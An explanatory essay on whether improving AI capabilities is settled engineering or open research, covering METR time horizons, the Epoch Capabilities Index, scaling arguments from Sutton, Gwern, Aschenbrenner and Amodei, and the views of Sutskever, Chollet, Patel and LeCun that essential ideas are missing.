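# Is AI capabilities research settled engineering or open research, and what does the answer mean for forecasts?

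## What is being asked, and how AI systems are improved today

People have long disagreed about what it will take to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable. One side holds that the methods developers already know will be enough, given more computing power, data and engineering. The other holds that future capabilities are unsolved research problems that require ideas nobody has had yet.

Whether AI capabilities research is settled engineering or open research matters most to people who try to predict when AI will advance. In settled engineering, people know the method and can estimate the results in advance from the resources they spend. Open research depends on ideas that no one has found yet, so nobody knows the method or the date of success. Forecasters who treat AI as engineering can predict a date by extending a spending curve, while those who treat it as research must instead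 estimate how often new ideas appear.

Much of the argument is confused because "settled" can mean three things. It can mean that developers know the training method well enough for another competent team to repeat it. It can mean that they can predict the results of spending ten times more on it. Or it can mean that the method can reach the capability in question with enough spending.

Knowing how to build something doesn't always mean knowing how well it will perform or whether it will achieve its goal. Before construction starts on an ordinary road bridge, its engineers know how to build it, can calculate the load it will bear, and have no doubt that it will reach the other bank. Fusion physicists also know how to build their machines, and for decades they have used magnets to hold hot hydrogen in place and heated it until its nuclei fuse. They are much less sure how the gas will behave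 in a machine several times larger, and nobody has yet shown that such a machine can produce electricity at a price people will pay.

An AI laboratory that has trained ten models knows how to train an eleventh, but that knowledge alone doesn't help much in predicting what the eleventh will be able to do. A scaling law is a fitted formula linking a model's error to its size, data or compute. Researchers may be able to use one to forecast the error of next year's model closely and still not know whether lower error will ever give a model the ability to do a scientist's job.

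In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call whether existing methods are sufficient "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. They too separate whether the present trend continues from "whether the trajectory is pointed at the right destination".

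### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input most relevant to the part being processed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building on this design into stages.

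Developers first collect text, code and images from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain the model on this data. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's weights. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is why so much of the debate is about compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to do what a user asks.

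Post-training refines the base model. In some of it, the model learns to imitate worked examples, and in some, it learns from people's ratings of its answers. The method that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task such as a maths problem or a piece of code, an automatic check determines whether the result is correct, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This method doesn't require worked solutions, but it does require a check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as a case where success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm for the method to apply easily.

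A finished model can also do better by computing for longer before it answers. "Reasoning" models, which arrived in late 2024, do this by writing out intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and defends this line by line. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and favours the coffee beans. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does. On the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest.

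AI systems also include ordinary software around the model. Developers call this software scaffolding when it lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and they call the combination an agent. A model can take in only so much text at once (about a million tokens, or word fragments, for GPT-6 Astra), and long jobs exceed that limit. Earlier versions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handled this by summarising the work so far, but each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. OpenAI has since let the model keep notes and search its earlier sessions. This is a change to the scaffolding, but it still affects what the system can finish.

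Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when a model is in use, though larger pretraining runs still help. "Existing methods" therefore covers more than it did a few years ago, and anyone who says existing methods will or won't suffice should specify which ones they mean.

### What is routine and what is experiment

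Much of the work in a laboratory is routine, in that staff know what to do and roughly what results to expect. They filter data, keep huge numbers of chips running together, write additional automatically checked tasks of a kind that has already worked, and alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets its specification. This work can still be very hard. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

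Staff run experiments when they want to change the recipe. A researcher who suspects that a different architecture, learning rule or mixture of data would help trains models with and without the change and compares them. The main uncertainties are whether the idea works at all and, if it does, whether a gain on a small model carries over to a large one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses Anthropic's term for the successes, "compute multipliers". A new method that reaches the old result with half the compute is a multiplier of two. If the laboratory also triples its training compute, its effective compute (training compute times the multiplier) rises sixfold. Cotra points out that finding multipliers takes compute as well as researchers' labour, because each idea has to be tested.

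The boundary between settled engineering and open research is not entirely firm. A laboratory may not know which of its hundred experiments will work and still be fairly confident that several will. Each experiment is then open research, but a manager may be able to plan around the laboratory's yearly output.

### The time horizon

Two measures of progress recur in the debate. The better known is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

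METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as each task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the model six times on every task. The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. In symbols, with t for the human time, the chance of success is

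p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where the fit has to find only a and b. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p equals 0.8. The second is always shorter, because the curve slopes down: a model succeeds more dependably on shorter tasks.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be large. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Between those two lengths, the odds of success fall from four to one to even, or by about 43% for every doubling of task length. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of around half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% figure, since measuring one properly would take many more very short tasks. The 80% figure isn't separate evidence from the 50% figure,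 because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the two horizons independently, as METR (2026) notes in a discussion of the measure's limits.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The person is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The model succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks all have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most paid work lacks.

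How far to trust these figures depends on what they are used for. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed. Only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%.

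The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than their level, provided the tasks stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

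By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it introduced longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the leading models' horizon at about a working week.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

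The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. A single benchmark can't track progress over several years because it stops separating models as they approach full marks. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore fits all models and benchmarks together. It gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness (how sharply scores rise with capability), choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, the fit can place the two tests on a single scale.

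Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. When the index began, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between those two models would correspond to a horizon about 16 times longer. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a rating, which can shift slightly as new data come in. The index also shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a model that excels in a narrow area may rate poorly.

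A model can rate highly and still fall short at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

### The answer depends on the target

Suppose the target is next year's score on a coding benchmark. The method is known, the task can be checked automatically, and the trend has to be extended by only a year. Few people on either side of the debate would call this open research.

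AI research is harder to automate. Much of it is coding that can be checked, but it also involves choosing what to try, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that AI might soon take over all AI research without progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back. Forecasts often blur these two outcomes.

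AGI is the most distant and least clearly defined of these targets. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use around the term. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", whereas a stricter definition requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another scores models on ten domains of human cognition, with GPT-4 reaching 27% and GPT-5 57%. Forecasts can differ by decades because of wording alone, even when forecasters agree about the research. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap may reflect the difference between a capability existing somewhere and the economy having adopted it, which Sarma and colleagues treat as separate stages.

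Even people who agree on AGI as the target hold four different positions on what reaching it will take. The first group thinks existing methods are enough, given more compute, more data and steady refinement. The second thinks essential ideas are still missing. They accept that today's methods work and may keep improving, but deny that they lead to AGI. The third agrees that new ideas are necessary, but expects them to arrive regularly enough to forecast. The fourth expects AI systems to do whatever research is left, and can now cite METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Cotra summarises it, the assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted.

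## The view that existing methods are enough

People who think existing methods will lead to AGI believe developers already have the main ingredients: large neural networks, varied data, a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement, and growing amounts of compute. They rarely claim that research is over, but they think the remaining work is to supply more of each ingredient and fix familiar kinds of faults.

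### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The view owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He gives four cases. Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once researchers combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs full of expert knowledge about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

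Sutton's explanation is that built-in knowledge helps straight away, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods such as search and learning can use all of it.

Sutton's argument leaves room for further discoveries. Deep neural networks, which rely even less on human knowledge, later outperformed the statistical speech models that won in the 1970s. General methods may keep winning even if a new one replaces the current one. Sutton has since become a critic of language models.

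In 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, called the "strong scaling hypothesis". It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do that.

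Gwern explains why predicting text should lead to intelligence by tracing how a model's error falls as it learns. The error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that guesses blindly has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers the error to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Humans have an error of about 0.7 bits.

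The remaining gap between how well models and people predict text is small, but it includes the hard cases. Suppose a sentence of about 70 characters mentions Janelle and later needs "he" or "she". A model that picks the pronoun at random loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character, on a mistake that no human reader would miss. Keeping track of which people in a story have died improves the average even less. A model that predicted as well as people do would have to get such things right.

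Gwern admits that this argument alone never seemed convincing. A model with low enough error would have to understand a great deal, but training one might take more text than exists. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its error kept falling along the curve that smaller models had followed. Even so, Gwern calculated that up to a thousand times more compute would cut the error by about another 30%, and did not know what new abilities that would bring.

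### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the hypothesis into a forecast by counting tenfold increases in effective compute. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could replace an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by AGI.

Frontier training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly three. Better algorithms had been adding about as much again. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten every year. Aschenbrenner's totals, in orders of magnitude, are:

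| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

His best guess for the later period is 5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. If a similar increase in effective compute brings a similar jump in ability, the resulting models will outperform people with doctorates. He concedes that the comparison with children is rough.

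Aschenbrenner leaves a third source of gains out of the sum because it is hard to measure. He calls it "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. METR started from the same GPT-4 base model and raised success on its agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. GPT-4 could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens, which he equates to a few minutes of human thought, while he equates millions of tokens to months. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its errors and keep going, and the first reasoning models arrived a few months later.

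About two of the five orders of magnitude in Aschenbrenner's forecast come from algorithms that nobody had yet found, although the forecast is known for relying on straight lines on a graph. He argues that the long-run trend is steady even though individual discoveries look random. He also warns of a "data wall". Frontier models already train on much of the internet, and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expects progress to plateau without a new method. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, surpassed human level by playing against itself, and he calls finding an equivalent for language models "a key research problem". He expects laboratories to solve it mainly because deep learning has overcome every earlier obstacle.

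The same reasoning leads him to expect AGI fairly soon or possibly much later. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than years. He expects the industry to pass through about ten of them this decade. After that, he expects training budgets to approach the most the economy can afford, and each further tenfold increase to take far longer.

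### What the laboratories have claimed

The most quoted statement of the view came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in his January 2025 post *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The traditional sense is the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In the same post, Altman wrote that there was "still so much we don't know" and that he expected more twists and turns. Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). The post is compatible with a modest reading, in which knowing how to build AGI means knowing which experiments to run next.

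Altman has since made stronger claims about how advanced AI is. In July 2026, he called AGI very close and GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview. In December, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and able to discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In neither remark did he say how much of the remaining work depends on new methods.

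In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and two kinds of adjustment that keep the calculation numerically stable.

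Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, but GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the web. Developers likewise started reinforcement learning with maths contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He says Anthropic finds that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time.

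His target is "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the interfaces people use for digital work. He gave 90% odds of getting there within ten years, and about even odds within one to three. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and half to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel.

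The 90% doesn't measure Amodei's confidence in existing methods, because ten years is plenty of time for new ideas. He was less sure about existing methods, saying that pretraining, reinforcement learning and the model's ability to learn from its context "may just be enough", but that he didn't know for certain.

By June, Amodei sounded more confident. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws held for another year or two, they would probably lead to the country of geniuses. Anthropic was more careful in a paper that month, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. It called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could give Claude the judgement to drive AI progress on its own.

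Google DeepMind has long been further from the strong hypothesis. In 2020, Gwern attributed to it a "weak scaling hypothesis", the view that researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, but that each piece will then scale. *From AGI to ASI*, a recent report by DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also gives scaling no special status among the four routes from AGI to superintelligence that it discusses. The other three are paradigm shifts, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves itself.

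### The argument in four premises

Put together, these sources support an argument of roughly this form:

1. General methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten hand-built ones.
2. Obstacles that experts expected to need a breakthrough gave way to scale or to a modest change of method.
3. The gaps that remain, such as memory, reliability and long tasks, are ones that more training tasks and engineering can close.
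4. Companies have committed the money and chips for several more rounds of scaling.

Sutton's history supports the first of these well. For the obstacles, Aschenbrenner's best example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. The researchers wrote that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%.

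Most of the dispute is about the remaining gaps. Progress on computer use supports the optimists. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. Memory supports them less clearly. Amodei told Patel that longer context "isn't a research problem" because developers have to train on longer inputs and find enough chip memory to serve them. Patel objected that context lengths had barely grown in about two years and that models get worse as the context fills up. He still has a point ten months later, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in more than a million tokens in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra's limit is about the same. OpenAI has instead reduced the problem by adding notes and session searches to Codex, which is also engineering, but not the kind Amodei described.

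Capital spending by the biggest data-centre companies is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2026), but it can't keep growing indefinitely. Aschenbrenner thinks a trillion-dollar training cluster is close to the feasible limit. That is 10 to 100 times as large as the clusters he considered very likely by 2027.

Revenue also limits how fast a company can take those steps. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Amodei told Patel that if this growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and he could order compute to match. But if he did so and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. Later rounds of scaling therefore depend on customer spending as well as on whether scaling works.

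### A weaker claim that may be enough

A more modest version of the view is that existing methods might automate most office work, or AI research itself, even if they never produce models that learn as people do. This is easier to defend because a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Amodei grants that models need far more text than a person ever reads. But they also know more than any one person and can take in a million words of background at once. He thinks these strengths are enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue even if nobody solves continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns on the job.

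Patel tested the claim against the work of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He rated language models seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, and he had no way to help them improve as he would with an employee. Amodei replied that a capable enough model could read the history of edits, watch earlier interviews, look at how viewers responded and ask questions. He said programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs is written down.

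Patel's answer shows that the office-work claim depends on what employees learn on the job. If most of it is in files, or could be recorded at a reasonable cost, long context and good notes may replace continual learning, but they won't if much of it is tacit. None of the six models that Hong tried at Epoch AI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which suggests that something is still missing, though that could be continual learning or ordinary reliability.

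The claim about AI research requires models to have a narrower range of abilities, but possibly stronger ones. Aschenbrenner writes that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough", because they can then remove the remaining obstacles, including slow progress in robotics. On this view, existing methods need only produce a good AI researcher, which could then discover the rest. The hard part is judging what to try, which Anthropic's paper left uncertain.

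### The speakers' interests

Many people who make these claims profit when others believe them. When Altman published *Reflections*, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and didn't expect a profit until 2029, according to Time. Time also described a reported agreement with Microsoft that defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors. Fortune (2026) called an essay Amodei published in January as much a "marketing message" as a prophecy, but added that this didn't make him insincere.

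One reply is that laboratory leaders also say things that could cost them money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and Fortune notes that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business customers, which weakens the call as evidence of candour. Anthropic's doubt about its own training methods is harder to explain as marketing, especially as the company was filing to go public.

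Another reply is based on capital investment, which Sarma and colleagues describe as informed bets by people with "skin in the game". But these are partly bets on revenue. Altman has said that in 2025 OpenAI feared its revenue might not keep up with its compute purchases, and moved into consumer apps and media partly to have a use for the chips. That same year, he said he was confident about AGI. A company can trust its research while doubting its sales, so outsiders can't infer its confidence in the method directly from how much compute it buys.

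People also don't always say what would benefit them financially. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had a strong incentive to promote AGI, yet before Altman's post he had called categorical declarations about reaching it on existing hardware "ungrounded". It makes sense to give the executives' confidence little weight and judge the argument on evidence that others can check. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

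### When every new method counts as engineering

The claim that no new ideas are needed may be impossible to refute. If someone invents a method that works, supporters can call it engineering afterwards. Gwern noticed in 2022 that critics do this too. They had doubted that larger models would work at all, then dismissed the results as obvious and "just 'engineering'".

Whether progress on MATH required new algorithms depends on what counts as a new algorithm. Google's Minerva, which reached 50% in 2022, answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. Around the same time, researchers found that models do much better at maths when they write out their steps. Aschenbrenner calls this a small algorithmic tweak and counts the MATH result against people who expected to need a breakthrough. But the MATH paper had called for new algorithms, and these techniques could qualify.

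Supporters can answer that they described the path in advance. In 2020, Gwern asked whether people would soon be discussing a vastly larger model that handled text, images and video, predicted text in both directions, and learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes". Much of that came true, but the leading language models still mainly predict what comes next rather than text in both directions. Amodei also listed seven ingredients in advance, though one of them, "an objective that can scale", is loose enough to cover almost any future training method.

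It is fairer to separate engineering from research by what people knew before the work began. By this standard, writing out steps was research in 2021, even though the answer turned out to be simple. Reasoning models were also research in mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner could guess the direction but could not specify a method. Adding more reinforcement learning tasks in 2026 looks closer to engineering, at least inside the laboratories. Outsiders can't check this because, as Patel pointed out in February, nobody had published a scaling law for it.

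The strong view is most vulnerable on continual learning. Amodei said there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and that longer context was one of several ideas for doing so. If AGI needs continual learning, and longer context and better notes don't provide it, then existing methods were not enough, even if the eventual solution looks obvious.

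## The view that essential ideas are still missing

People who think essential ideas are missing usually name something specific that current training leaves out. Most still expect larger models and more reinforcement learning to bring improvements, including some very profitable ones.

### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to start the era of scaling, thinks it is over. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep learning boom, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, and now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried one idea after another to see what happened, and that 2020 to 2025, give or take a year, was an age of scaling. He said the field is now back to research, "just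 with big computers".

Scaling took over partly because it is easy to invest in. A company that uses a known recipe to put more compute and data into a larger network can be confident of getting a better model, while a company that hires researchers to come up with new ideas can't be confident of that. Nearly everyone therefore adopted the same recipe, and Sutskever thinks there are now more AI companies than ideas. He also thinks the recipe is reaching its limits. Pretraining data is finite, and although he expects a hundred times more scale to make a difference, he doesn't believe it would transform what models can do.

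Companies have moved much of their compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but Sutskever hesitates to call even this scaling. A model may take thousands of steps on a task and learn only from the grade at the end, so the method can use a lot of compute to produce little learning. He would rather ask whether companies could use the same compute more productively.

His main complaint is that models generalise poorly, meaning they are bad at applying what they have learned to new cases. He describes a model that does very well on hard tests but introduces a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first one.

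Sutskever explains the mismatch by imagining two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agrees that the second student would have the better career. Models resemble the first student but are even more specialised, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever also suspects that developers pick reinforcement learning tasks with public benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores faster than ability elsewhere.

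One objection is that people don't really learn from so few examples, because evolution has already given them much of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because people can already recognise cars well enough by the age of five. But maths and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that people may "have just better machine learning, period".

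If Sutskever is right, better learning is physically possible, since brains do it, but we can infer little from that about how hard it will be to find. He admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the job harder. He says he has opinions about the missing principle but can't discuss them in public, so nobody outside SSI can judge them.

He expects the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out", although companies could still earn enormous revenue from it. He estimated that it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result, which means between 2030 and 2045. The early part of that range overlaps with Amodei's forecast, so believing that an essential idea is missing doesn't require forecasting a distant date.

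Sutskever's position also suits his company, which could hardly win a contest of scale. At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever argued that SSI had enough compute to prove a new idea, since AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger sizes, so a company with 50 ideas needs compute to find out which one is the next transformer.

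SSI has since acquired more money and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported the hardware deal in July. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion. If the product turns out to be a language model, Sutskever's ideas may add to present methods more than replace them.

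### Learning from fewer examples

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given number of examples. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet used this idea to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. By that definition, a high score on a familiar task is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough training data. Chollet's ARC puzzles therefore each give only a few examples of a coloured grid changing according to an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

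Current training seems badly suited to learning from a few examples. Each example changes the model's weights only slightly, so the model needs to see a fact or technique many times, in many forms, to use it reliably. A trained model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but how well it does so depends on what it learned in training.

Chollet has had to revise his assessment at least once. Language models did poorly on ARC for years, until OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with far more compute. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance but denied that o3 was AGI, and he and his colleagues later released harder versions of the test. The result showed that a language model could solve unfamiliar puzzles. It was weaker evidence that one could do so efficiently, since o3 had trained on vastly more material than any person and used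 a great deal of computation on each puzzle.

### Learning on the job

Patel is the best-known advocate of the idea that continual learning is the main gap. A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can't improve the way his video editors do. In a 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. After each failure, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next one, but no set of instructions would produce a saxophonist. He guessed that by about 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

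Developers could in principle keep training a model on each customer's work. But training on a narrow set of new experiences tends to damage abilities the model already had, and someone has to turn the experience into training material. Patel pointed out in the Sutskever interview that a senior researcher can teach a junior one without designing a curriculum or an automatic check. The senior researcher shows the junior some code and talks through a problem, and the junior picks up a way of thinking.

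Sutskever goes further and argues that continual learning should change what people mean by AGI. People usually picture a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard, he says, a human is not an AGI, because people start with some basic skills and learn the rest. He imagines releasing a system like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel notes that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and merge what they had learned, which people can't do. If continual learning is missing, finding a way to do it could change AI's abilities very quickly.

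Sutton has a more fundamental objection to language models. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate what people would say and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action was right or wrong. He wants agents that learn continually from the consequences of their actions, and he expects them to overtake language models. That would be another case of his bitter lesson, with human-written text in the role of built-in knowledge.

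Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly answers Sutton's objection, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But it learns this way only during training, and only on tasks that developers set up in advance.

### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks language is the wrong place to start. Fortune (2025) quoted him, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models. He wants a system with a world model, which would let it predict what will happen next in its surroundings and how its own actions would change them. Infants learn much of this by watching and touching things, well before they can talk.

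Training a network to predict video is a hard way to get a world model, because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. No system can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, for example. LeCun's designs therefore predict an abstract description of the next scene that omits such detail.

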